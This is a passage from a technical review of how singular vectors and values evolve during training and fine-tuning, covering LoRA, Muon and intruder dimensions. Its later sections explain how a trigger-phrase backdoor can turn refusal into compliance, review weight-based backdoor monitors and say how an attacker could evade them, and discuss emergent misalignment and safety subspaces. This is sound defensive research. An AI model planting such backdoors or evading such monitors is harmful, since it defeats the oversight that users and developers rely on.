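Growth is slow at first because each matrix passes only a weak signal to the other, and slow again at the end because little error remains. The process takes time roughly proportional to τ/sᵢ, so stronger modes finish sooner.

Suppose the target is the earlier 2 × 2 matrix with singular values 20 and 5, and both modes start at 0.01.

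| Time | Strong mode (target 20) | Weak mode (target 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1τ | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 0.2τ | 11.97 | 0.07 |
| 0.3τ | 19.76 | 0.19 |
| 0.6τ | 20.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.9τ | 20.00 | 4.71 |

At 0.3τ the network has learned 99% of the strong mode and 4% of the weak one, so W₂W₁ is close to a rank-1 matrix.

This order depends on depth. For L matrices the equation becomes τ da/dt = La^(2−2/L)(s − a). With L = 1 the right side is s − a, so a single linear layer trained on these inputs would cover the same fraction of the remaining distance for both modes in the same time.

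No singular vector of W₂W₁ turns in the exact solution, because the special start has already put them all in place. From small random weights they do have to turn, and the early equations show how. While W₂W₁ is still tiny, the error is almost exactly M, which gives

τ d(W₁vᵢ)/dt ≈ sᵢW₂ᵀuᵢ
τ d(W₂ᵀuᵢ)/dt ≈ sᵢW₁vᵢ

The sum of these two hidden vectors grows as e^(sᵢt/τ), while their difference shrinks at the same rate. They soon coincide, so W₁ writes the mode to the same hidden direction that W₂ reads it from. The strongest mode also outgrows the others, which turns the leading singular vectors of both matrices towards it. In the example, by 0.1τ the strong mode has grown about 4.5 times as much as the weak one within each matrix, although the network has learned less than 3% of the strong mode. Most of the turning can therefore happen before the output changes much.

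In simulations that started from small random weights, Saxe and colleagues found curves close to those the formula predicts. A network with a tanh nonlinearity behaved similarly on their task, but they warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

### Measurements in nonlinear networks

In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same behaviour in four practical networks: an image classifier (VGG-16), an image generator, a speech recogniser and a 12-layer transformer language model. In nearly all of the networks' weight matrices, the largest singular values grew faster than the rest, as the linear theory predicts.

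To find out when the vectors settle, they compared each checkpoint at time t with the final one at time T, using

|uᵢ(t) · uᵢ(T)| × |vᵢ(t) · vᵢ(T)|

for the first 100 ranks. The leading pairs reached their final directions earlier than the lower ones. In VGG-16, agreement rose sharply midway through training, probably because the learning rate dropped tenfold at that point.

Linear algebra alone would produce some of this pattern, because the wider gaps between the leading singular values make their vectors turn less and swap ranks less often. Every curve must also end at 1, and a falling learning rate slows all turning towards the end. The study did not include a control with random updates, so it is unclear how much of the early settling comes from the gaps.

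Another of their experiments is more convincing because it doesn't use the final checkpoint as a reference. They trained a network for a while, copied it, and trained the copies to the end on differently ordered data. The copies finished with shared leading singular vectors unless they had split very early. Splitting after four epochs (passes through the data) was late enough in all four networks. VGG-16 trains for 164 epochs, so its leading directions were largely decided in the first few per cent of training, even though the vectors kept turning.

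The copies that shared leading singular vectors were also the ones whose weights could be averaged without raising the loss. Adding enough random noise to the weights after the fourth epoch removed both properties together. Copies that stay close to each other would have both properties anyway, so these results don't show that shared vectors make averaging work.

Networks that started from different random weights did not share leading singular vectors, even when the data came in the same order. The linear case suggests that this happens because the task fixes only the input patterns vᵢ and output patterns uᵢ, while the hidden directions between W₁ and W₂ come from the initial weights. Two networks can therefore learn the same modes and still have unrelated singular vectors on their hidden sides.

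The evidence on adjacent layers is less favourable to the theory. Many proofs for deep linear networks assume a balanced start, W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, which makes the left singular vectors of W₁ match the right singular vectors of W₂ if the singular values are distinct. Yunis and colleagues found no such match at the start of training. A weak match appeared among the top-ranked singular vectors soon afterwards and then became more diffuse. Very strong weight decay produced much closer alignment in the transformer, but not in the other three networks.

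They also trained a small image classifier on either true or random labels. Its middle layers became aligned in both cases, but the alignment lasted only with true labels. The layers trained on random labels also kept a higher effective rank, which measures how evenly the total is spread across the singular values. Both versions fitted their training data perfectly, so learning a training set doesn't require lasting alignment.

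### Delayed generalisation and weight decay

In "grokking", a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only after much more training. Yunis and colleagues reproduced this in a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo a fixed number. When they trained it on 30% of the data with strong weight decay, the error on unseen sums fell just as the weight matrices became nearly low-rank. Without weight decay, neither change happened before training ended.

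The singular directions with the largest singular values at the end of training started in the middle of the spectrum. Comparing directions of the same rank at different points in training would make this change in rank look like rotation, even if the directions stayed fixed.

When trained on 90% of the data, the network generalised without weight decay. Its singular values again became concentrated, but many were larger than 1, and the overall norm was much higher than in the grokked network. Generalisation therefore didn't require a small norm here. Both networks had low effective rank, though Yunis and colleagues don't claim that networks that generalise always do.

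Weight decay turns no singular vectors on its own, but combined with a gradient it acts selectively. In the two-matrix linear network, adding the penalty (λ/2)(‖W₁‖_F² + ‖W₂‖_F²) to half the squared error changes the growth equation to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − λ − a)

With λ = 6, the strong mode in the example settles at 14 instead of 20, and the weak mode shrinks to zero because its s, 5, is less than λ. In the practical networks, more weight decay similarly lowered the effective rank, and too much made all the weights collapse.

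In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) looked for an earlier sign of grokking in short windows of successive updates. Changes in the gaps between the windows' dominant modes preceded grokking in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and in 1 of 24 without. These modes are directions in the space of all parameters, so the result doesn't show when any one matrix's singular vectors rotate.

### How a direction emerges from random weights

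The solution of Saxe and colleagues assumes that the weights start out very small. Practical networks start with larger random weights, whose singular values fill the Marchenko–Pastur range, or "bulk". A learned direction becomes a leading singular vector only once it is strong enough for its singular value to rise above this bulk. Physicists call this threshold the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

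Park and colleagues give a case where every step can be calculated. One linear layer with D inputs and N outputs learns to copy a rank-1 "teacher" matrix uvᵀ. The inputs are uncorrelated, and the initial weights have standard deviation g/√D. After n gradient steps with learning rate η, the weights are

W = qW(0) + (1 − q)uvᵀ, with q = (1 − η)ⁿ

The random part shrinks while the teacher's part grows. In the limit of large matrices, u and v first show up in the leading singular vectors at step

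n = ln(1 + g(N/D)^(1/4)) / (−ln(1 − η))

For g = 1, N/D = 0.5 and η = 0.01, this is step 61. By then q is 0.54 and the loss has fallen by 70%, mostly because the random weights have shrunk, but the leading singular vectors are still unrelated to the teacher. The cosine between the leading left vector and u then rises to about 0.60 by step 70 and 0.90 by step 100. The singular vector turns suddenly because the teacher's component of W has become large enough relative to the random bulk. What the layer does never changes suddenly, since W moves in a straight line towards the teacher throughout, slowing a little at each step.

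The formula for n is exact only for this linear layer. For tanh and ReLU networks, Park and colleagues calculate the first step and use simulations for later ones, which show a similar transition. (Xie and Alanwar apply a related threshold to LoRA updates of matrices that are already trained.)

An outlying value can also disappear later in training or be unrelated to the task. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud show both in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026). In their two-layer tanh network, they tracked the eigenvalues of W + Wᵀ rather than singular values. Outliers left the bulk early in training, and the bulk later broadened and absorbed them. In an attention model, the key matrix also developed outliers, but these overlapped with the teacher's direction no more than expected by chance. A gap at the top of a spectrum is therefore weak evidence that the vectors above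 it are relevant to the task.

Deep networks are harder to analyse because each gradient step depends on the random initial weights, whereas the standard theory assumes the added signal is independent of them. Lauditi and colleagues account for this dependence and derive a condition for when outliers leave the bulk, both in infinitely wide nonlinear networks trained for a fixed number of steps on small batches and in linear networks whose width is comparable to the input dimension. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, matched their theory well. The bulk stayed in place while a few singular values moved out of it, at nearly the same pace for widths from 256 to 2,048.

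GPT-style language models trained on 4 billion tokens did not fit this pattern, because the whole distribution of their singular values changed shape. An image classifier trained on the many classes of ImageNet behaved similarly. Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the large number of outputs causes this. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a model of width 768 must learn far more than a handful of directions. In their linear model, the bulk of the singular values also changes shape, though they solve it for only one training step.

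This makes it risky to treat a language model's top few singular vectors as learned and the rest as noise. Many learned directions probably have closely spaced singular values, so even a small fine-tuning update can mix them.

### What the optimiser changes

Gradient descent learns strong modes sooner, which opens gaps between modes early in training. Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, removes much of this advantage. It keeps a running average of the gradients, called the momentum matrix. If this matrix has the SVD PSQᵀ, Muon changes W by −ηPQᵀ. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) notes that this gives every component the same coefficient. Practical versions approximate PQᵀ without computing an SVD.

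*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) solves an idealised, momentum-free version of Muon for deep linear networks with the same kind of special start. Within each matrix, every mode grows at the same constant rate until it is learned. In the two-mode example, each matrix's share of the weak mode must grow from 0.1 to √5, or 2.24, and its share of the strong mode from 0.1 to √20, or 4.47. The weak mode therefore finishes first, in about half the time the strong mode needs. At that point the strong mode has reached 5 of its final 20. Until then the two singular values are equal, so the matrix doesn't determine the individual singular vectors.

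Real networks show part of this flattening. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) finds that in small language models, Muon preserved the stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm), while the optimiser AdamW made it collapse. In a matched vision transformer, AdamW caused no collapse and performed better than Muon. In *Muon Meets Mamba*, Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026) also doubt that flatter spectra explain Muon's gains. In a 130-million-parameter model without attention layers, Muon reduced the ratio of largest to smallest singular value in whichever projection it trained, but the projection with the better ratio was not the one where Muon helped.

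If Muon does leave smaller gaps between singular values, the same fine-tuning update should rotate the singular vectors of a Muon-trained model further than those of an AdamW-trained one. A larger angle would then be due more to the original optimiser than to the fine-tuning.

Muon also limits how much a single step can concentrate in the leading singular directions. For a d × d matrix with full-rank momentum, PQᵀ is orthogonal, so exactly k/d of the step's energy lies along the top k output directions and exactly k/d along the top k input directions, whatever the data. Yang and colleagues measure the share with at least one side inside the top-k subspaces, which must therefore lie between k/d and 2k/d. For k = 128 and d = 4,096, that range is 3.1% to 6.25%. The share expected by chance is 6.15%, so one exact Muon step can exceed chance by only about 0.1 percentage points. A larger concentration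 can build up only over many steps, as consistent changes add together and the others cancel.

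## The singular vectors of the update itself

Comparing the singular vectors of W and W + ΔW shows how far the update rotated them. Decomposing ΔW itself shows which input directions the update acts on, which output directions it maps them to, and how strongly. These two analyses can give very different pictures of an update's importance. In an earlier example, an unimportant update turned W's singular vectors by 32 degrees because two singular values were nearly equal. Conversely, an update that determines what a model does can leave W's singular vectors almost unchanged.

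Suppose W = diag(20, 5, 0.1), and that the first output direction pushes a model to comply with a request while the third pushes it to refuse. A secret phrase that never occurs in ordinary text produces the input (0, 0, 1). W maps this to (0, 0, 0.1), a weak push towards refusal. Fine-tuning then adds 0.5 to the top-right entry of W. The phrase now produces (0.5, 0, 0.1), so the model complies, while any input whose third component is zero gives the same output as before. Security researchers call this change a backdoor and the phrase its trigger.

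The update turns no singular vector of W by more than 1.5 degrees and changes no singular value by more than 0.1%. This small turn is enough to change the response to the trigger because v₁ gains an overlap of 0.025 with the trigger's direction, and W multiplies that overlap by 20. The SVD of ΔW, by contrast, has a single term, with singular value 0.5, which maps the trigger's direction to the compliance direction.

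A real update has thousands of terms, and when some of its singular values are nearly equal, the corresponding singular vectors can be arbitrary. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the leading terms correspond to anything the model learned.

### Comparing an update with the original weights

Hu and colleagues made an early attempt in 2021, when they introduced LoRA. They studied adapters for the query and value matrices of GPT-3, mostly in layer 48 of 96, and first checked whether adapters of different ranks learn the same directions. They took the top i right singular vectors of the thin matrix A from a rank-8 adapter and the top j from a rank-64 adapter, and computed

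φ = ‖VᵢᵀVⱼ′‖_F² / min(i, j)

This similarity is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one and 0 if the two are perpendicular. For unrelated subspaces it averages max(i, j)/d, which is at most about 0.005 here because GPT-3 is 12,288 wide. The leading directions had a similarity above 0.5, and the others overlapped far less. Hu and colleagues concluded that most of the other directions might be noise. This is consistent with the results on WikiSQL, a task of turning questions into database queries, where adapters on both matrices scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64.

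One weakness is that A isn't unique. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out that BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible R. The span of A's rows is the same for every R, but R can change which direction in that span is the top singular vector. Decomposing BA avoids this problem.

Hu and colleagues then compared ΔW with the query matrix W_Q. If U and V hold the left and right singular vectors of ΔW, then UᵀW_QV describes how W_Q already maps the update's input directions onto the update's output directions. They repeated the calculation with the leading singular vectors of W_Q and with random vectors in place of U and V.

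| Frobenius norm | r = 4 | r = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| UᵀW_QV, directions of ΔW | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| UᵀW_QV, leading directions of W_Q | 21.67 | 37.71 |
| UᵀW_QV, random directions | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| ΔW itself | 6.91 | 3.57 |

The ratio of the last row to the first, which they called the amplification factor, is about 21.5 at rank 4 and 1.9 at rank 64. They interpreted this to mean that LoRA greatly amplifies a few features that the model had already learned but did not emphasise.

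The first row supports part of this. At rank 4, the norm of W_Q projected onto the update's directions was sixteen times the norm for random directions, so the update built on existing structure. But the amplification factor is poor evidence of amplification, because an update of the same size in random directions would score about 345. The factor also tends to fall as r grows, since the random baseline in its denominator is proportional to r. A norm also has no sign, so an update that reversed W_Q's effect would get the same score as one that strengthened it. A more direct test would compute uᵢᵀW_Qvᵢ for each term of ΔW. A positive value means amplification, a negative one suppression, and a value near zero a new connection.

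The update lay mostly outside W_Q's leading directions. The similarity between its top four directions and the top 10% of W_Q's was just over 0.2, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. But the update was large enough that it could plausibly add a new vector, called an intruder dimension, to W_Q's leading ones. The largest singular value of the rank-4 update must be at least 3.5, while the 5th to 64th singular values of W_Q average about 4.

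### How concentrated ordinary updates are

Full fine-tuning does not restrict an update to a few directions as LoRA does, but some directions can still stand out. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-0.5B was fine-tuned on 10,000 instruction examples, the top direction of ΔW held 4.2% of its energy on average, compared with 0.6% for the difference between two random initialisations. The leading directions are therefore not noise, though most of the energy is spread across many weaker directions.

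We can infer little about what the model learned from how concentrated the update is, so we have to look at the directions themselves. The top direction's share was 4.0% after training on Wikipedia, 3.8% after Python code, and 9.0%, the highest of all, after Wikipedia text with its words shuffled. Altaf also trained on preference pairs, and the share was 5.8% with the real labels and 5.7% with half of them randomly swapped. The main public base version of OLMo 2 1B turned out to be unrelated to the fine-tuned release, with a cosine similarity of 0.00, yet their difference was about as concentrated as the real fine-tuning update.

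### The turn of a rank-one adapter

The simplest case is a LoRA adapter of rank 1. Its update has only one term, so the single column b of B gives the output direction and the single row of A gives the input direction.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that one such rank-1 adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They also reported that the direction of b changed abruptly during training, which coincided with a sharp change in the model's behaviour.

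Their measure, which Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe and reuse, compares b at three moments. At each step t it is the cosine between

b(t − 5) − b(t)  and  b(t + 5) − b(t)

If b moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the value is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1.

This measures turns in the path of b rather than rotation of b itself. If b has length 1 and moves by 0.01 every five steps, a right-angle turn in its path changes b's own direction by at most 0.6 degrees over the next five steps. Noise can also produce a peak. The value averages 0 when successive movements are unrelated, so it can rise from −1 just because learning has slowed and random variation between batches dominates. Rao and colleagues exclude only the smallest movements, those shorter than 0.0035.

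They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, using the same kind of rank-1 adapter. They then trained the model on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. During the first phase the measure spiked at step 200, but they found no matching change in the share of misaligned answers. The later phases had no such spike. The measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

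This failure to replicate the link between the turn and the behaviour is not decisive, because Rao and colleagues compare the spike in the rank-1 run with misalignment scores from a separate run with rank-32 adapters. They also tested behaviour only at every 25th checkpoint, which is too coarse to time a change to within a few steps. The behavioural results were also fragile. About 40 safe examples initially seemed to realign the model and protect it from later misalignment, but the protection disappeared once the safe answers were as short as the risky ones.

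Even if the timing doesn't hold up, the adapter's final direction may still be informative. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code writes along a misalignment direction that the model already had. The LoRA update did so at 3.7 times the chance rate, while the full fine-tuning update was diffuse. This is evidence that the LoRA update is biased toward this direction. But if the rate refers to energy, chance is 1/5,120 in a model of this width, so the direction accounts for only 0.07% of the update.

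### Monitoring a model along the update's directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the singular vectors of ΔW to detect backdoors with only the weights of the fine-tuned model and its base, without knowing the trigger or having the training data. For each layer, they decompose the updates to the two matrices that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix, and keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each update.

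The monitor then computes the cosine between each of these directions and the residual stream at every token. It records the lowest and highest values on ordinary conversations and flags any input that falls outside this range. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one falls outside the range for a given direction with probability 2/n. The false alarm rate for t directions is therefore at most about 2t/n, which falls as the monitor processes more conversations.

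They tested it on models trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The table shows the share of triggered inputs flagged by the time the model had finished its answer. "Poisoned RLHF" means reinforcement learning from human feedback with tampered preference data.

| Training | Trigger type | Flagged | False alarms, ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | four types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
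| LoRA | multiple triggers | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | single or combined | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | multiple triggers | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned RLHF | single | 99.81% | 0.70% |

These are very good results for a method that sees no examples of the attack, although the 66.67% contradicts the paper's headline range of 93% to 100%. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the calibration chats contained some of that model's trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI". When they retrained the model with rarer triggers, the share flagged before it began answering rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end reached only 70%. Common words therefore explain at most part of the failure. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poorer data, also gave much weaker results, with 56% for combined triggers and 73% for multiple ones.

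The false alarm rates are low for a benchmark but could be a burden in practice. If ten requests in a million contain a trigger, a 0.5% false alarm rate means about 5,000 false alarms for ten attacks.

The direction that cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts in one poisoned model was the twelfth singular vector of its matrix, so a monitor that kept only the first few could have missed it. When Zhong and Raghunathan took singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights instead of from ΔW, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. The update's own vectors were more reliable, as the diag(20, 5, 0.1) example would suggest.

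Their checkpoints also show that detection can come before the behaviour. In the fully fine-tuned models, the monitor flagged every input with a single or combined trigger at step 100, but the backdoor matured only at around step 250. The monitor may be detecting that the model has learned to respond to an unusual string, whatever the response is.

The method also works on models trained to forget something. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of questions on hazardous topics in another model. Removing the flagged directions from a third model's residual stream and using a short prompt prefix raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82%. This result is stronger evidence that the directions help control the behaviour than detection alone.

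### Reading the directions as words

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly adapted these directions instead of rerunning the monitor. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, for example, adapts them to score whole checkpoints. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) convert the same left singular vectors into lists of tokens, so an auditor could find a backdoor without seeing a triggered input.

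Vocabulary projection is unreliable in early layers, so Petrowitsch and colleagues first multiply each direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the later layers, then apply the unembedding. They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, trained one of them in two ways, and made a second version of each with a penalty for behaving differently from the base model on ordinary prompts, for 12 cases in total. In 11 of them, the method ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour among its top ten tokens. Plain vocabulary projection did worse in all 12. Scoring requires knowing the right word in advance, so the results measure how good the lists are, not how often an auditor would succeed.

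They also searched for the trigger along the right singular vectors of the updates to matrices that read from the residual stream. The trigger ranked first or second whenever the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers. The input directions of ΔW show which inputs the fine-tuned model learned to detect, but someone still has to test whether a candidate trigger activates any hidden behaviour. The same control would help to interpret the step-100 detections in *Watch the Weights*.

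A second control is a set of harmless fine-tunes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures the length of ΔWx for each token's representation x, and finds that two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base largely agree on which tokens score high, with a correlation of 0.78. Most of that pattern comes from the base model rather than the new training. The search found the trigger when it compared each token's score with that token's scores in several clean fine-tunes, and found nothing without this comparison. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) summarises an update by its top 16 left singular vectors per matrix, and similarly marks down tokens that reference updates also bring up.

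An attacker can defeat all methods that rely on the output directions of ΔW. One way is to reorder a feed-forward layer's hidden neurons, which leaves the model's function unchanged but makes ΔW large in every direction. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this, as do Petrowitsch and colleagues. The large norm would look suspicious, though. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream is harder to spot, because ΔW is then zero for the matrices that write to it.

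### Does safety have its own subspace?

If safety training changes the weights along a few directions of its own, developers could protect those directions during later fine-tuning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none.

One study computed the left singular vectors of the update from a base model to its aligned version. It then fine-tuned the aligned model further, on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture, and projected the new updates onto the top k of those vectors. The share of energy retained grew in proportion to k, as it would for a random subspace, and was the same for useful and harmful updates. By this measure, neither kind of update was concentrated in the alignment directions.

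The directions still had more effect than random ones. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 models after training on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, when the researchers kept only half of the update's output directions. GPT-4o mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths accuracy: before / top half / random half / full update | Harmfulness: same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.47 / 0.55 / 0.52 / 0.60 | 1.55 / 1.80 / 1.68 / 2.16 |
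| 3B | 0.61 / 0.65 / 0.64 / 0.73 | 1.47 / 1.69 / 1.57 / 1.99 |
| 7B | 0.74 / 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.81 | 1.30 / 1.60 / 1.48 / 1.96 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading alignment directions are those where any update has a large effect, whether useful or harmful. The 1.5B model's results fit this well. In the 7B model, the top half produced more harmfulness than the random half but no more accuracy, which may indicate some separation between useful and harmful effects. But I would not rely on differences this small, because even keeping 99% of the directions cut the 7B model's harmfulness from 1.96 to about 1.65. Removing 1% of the energy shouldn't undo nearly half of the increase, so something else in the procedure probably contributes.

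They also compared the updates with each other, using almost the same overlap measure as Hu and colleagues. All pairs overlapped more than they would by chance, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. This is evidence against safety having its own subspace, because alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions and so should share that subspace. The useful and harmful updates started from the same model, which might account for their overlap. But a shared starting point can't explain the result in models that the researchers had tuned specifically for safety, where the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

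Both weight tests use only left singular vectors, so they show that safety and other skills write to similar output directions. Two updates could do that in response to different inputs, as when a backdoor uses an existing "comply" direction for a new trigger. Ponkshe and colleagues test the input side separately by comparing activations, and find that harmful prompts don't consistently overlap more with each other than with useful ones. But overlap between whole sets of prompts is a coarse test, and some defences work on the input side. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) restricts updates so that, to first order, they have no effect on a set of harmful inputs. After fine-tuning on three tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat kept an average harmful score of 2.40%, the same as before. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats safety and general learning as entangled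 in the original weights and tries to separate them by reparameterising the weights.

The negative result doesn't contradict *Watch the Weights* either. A monitor works if a trigger pushes the residual stream unusually far along some direction, even if ordinary text uses that direction too. A filter that deletes the direction from an update works only if nothing useful depends on it, which is a much stronger requirement.

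## New leading directions after low-rank fine-tuning

If one term of an update is strong enough, its output direction can become one of the leading singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often has this effect and full fine-tuning almost never does. They called the new vectors intruder dimensions and argued that these cause forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

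### How to find an intruder

The detection algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the SVD of the original matrix W and the fine-tuned matrix W′.
2. Take the first k left singular vectors of W′ (the main experiments use k = 10).
3. For each one, find its best-match cosine, ignoring sign, among all the left singular vectors of W.
4. Count the vector as an intruder if this best match is below a threshold ε, often 0.5.

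The count for a model is the sum over its weight matrices.

If W is square and has full rank, its left singular vectors span the whole output space, so an intruder is a combination of many old singular vectors, none of them dominant, rather than a direction that W lacked. In n dimensions, the intruder's largest absolute cosine similarity with any old singular vector can be as low as 1/√n, which is 1/64 for a matrix 4,096 wide.

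With ε = 0.5, a vector can count as an intruder even if it is a mix of only five old vectors, because its squared cosines with the old vectors add up to 1 and each must be below 0.25. An update that thoroughly mixes five or more vectors with nearly equal singular values can therefore produce "intruders" without changing the subspace those vectors span. This is unlikely among the top ten, because leading singular values tend to be far apart, but it becomes likelier further down the spectrum. When Shuttleworth and colleagues raised k for a Llama 2 model trained on code, full fine-tuning showed about as many intruders as LoRA. They suggest the reason is that code is very different from the pretraining text, but mixing among vectors with closely spaced singular values could give the same result.

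Some later work, such as *VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2025), treats intruders as directions outside W's column space, the set of outputs that W can produce. Because weight matrices typically have full rank, *VeFA* first discards W's smallest singular values, so a direction that W already had but barely used can count as new. Its fine-tuning method only rescales each input channel, which keeps the update inside the column space. But if W is square and has full rank, every possible update stays inside the column space, so staying inside it does not protect against intruders in the original sense. Scaling up one channel far enough would make the matching column of W a leading direction, and a column generally overlaps with many old singular vectors.

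### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks, and analysed Llama models that other groups had trained on mathematics, code or instructions. In RoBERTa, LoRA consistently produced intruders at ranks up to 16, but few or none at rank 64. In Llama 2 7B, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their top ten vectors, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9.

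During training, an intruder gradually moves up the ranking as its singular value grows, and its direction keeps changing. More training data produced more intruders, up to a point, but the random seed made little difference. Four LoRA variants also had intruders. Training only B, with A frozen and all of A's singular values equal to 1, produced far fewer intruders.

The decline with rank is harder to interpret because the learning rate also changed. In the RoBERTa experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues set LoRA's scaling constant α to twice the rank and kept the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024, so the learning rate fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. When they instead set α to 8 at every rank, intruders appeared at all ranks. If they kept the same product in those runs, the learning rate was also the same at every rank.

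Xie and Alanwar varied rank and learning rate separately for Mistral-7B, with α = 2r throughout, and their results point to the learning rate.

| Rank (learning rate 0.0002) | Matrices with an intruder | Learning rate (rank 256) | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49% | 0.000025 | 0% |
| 32 | 61% | 0.00005 | 3% |
| 64 | 66% | 0.0001 | 27% |
| 128 | 75% | 0.0002 | 91% |
| 256 | 91% | 0.0004 | 93% |

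At a fixed learning rate, intruder dimensions became more common as rank rose, which makes low rank a doubtful explanation for the RoBERTa pattern. This is consistent with the result at rank 2,048, where an adapter can spread its update much more widely.

### Shrinking the intruders

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for RoBERTa at several learning rates and compared the number of intruders with the loss on pretraining text. The rank correlation was 0.97 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for Llama 2. Neither model showed a significant correlation between the number of intruders and accuracy on the new task. A higher learning rate produces both more intruders and more forgetting, so the two would be correlated even if intruders didn't cause forgetting.

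They therefore tried an intervention. In each matrix that had an intruder, they took the one with the largest singular value and multiplied that singular value by λ:

W′ + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the term. In the table below, "forgetting" is the rise in pretraining loss that fine-tuning had caused.

| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
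|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 0.5 | −2.7% | −13.7% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.7 | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, code | 64 | 0.5 | −3.3% | −8.3% |

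The paper highlights the striking results in the first and fourth rows. Accuracy fell more in other cases, and the paper's statement that halving RoBERTa's intruders always reduced accuracy by less than 2% is wrong for the second row. Still, a mild reduction (λ = 0.9) lowered forgetting in every model and usually kept accuracy within 1% of its starting value.

As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank an old singular vector whose singular value was similar to the intruder's, and forgetting went up. So weakening a strong direction doesn't always reduce forgetting. But shrinking an old vector moves the matrix further from the original W, while shrinking an intruder at first moves it back towards W. We would expect opposite effects on forgetting even if intruders were no more harmful than the rest of the update.

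The squared distance from W is smallest when 1 − λ equals uᵀΔWv/σ, the share of the intruder's singular value that comes from the update. Shrinking the singular value further starts to remove W's own contribution along that direction. This may be why forgetting was slightly lower at λ = 0.3 than at λ = 0.1 in all three rank-1 RoBERTa models.

A fairer control would shrink the whole update, or a different part of it, by the same Frobenius norm. Without that control, the experiment shows that the intruder terms contribute to forgetting and that the model can often do the task without them at full strength, but not that they are worse than other parts of the update. They also can't be the only cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning had almost no intruders and caused more forgetting than LoRA in most of the comparisons.

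### The strength at which an intruder appears

In an appendix, Shuttleworth and colleagues note that adding a random direction with a strength above σ₁, W's largest singular value, should create an intruder. Xie and Alanwar derive a threshold below σ₁.

Take a square n × n matrix W and add a single term θabᵀ, where a and b are unit vectors. Suppose that the new matrix has a singular value z above σ₁, with singular vectors u and v. Writing out the two singular-vector equations and taking components along the old vectors gives

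uᵢ · u = θ [z(a · uᵢ)(b · v) + σᵢ(b · vᵢ)(a · u)] / (z² − σᵢ²)

So u has a component along every old uᵢ, and the component is larger when σᵢ is close to z. Multiplying by a · uᵢ and summing over i turns the left side into a · u.

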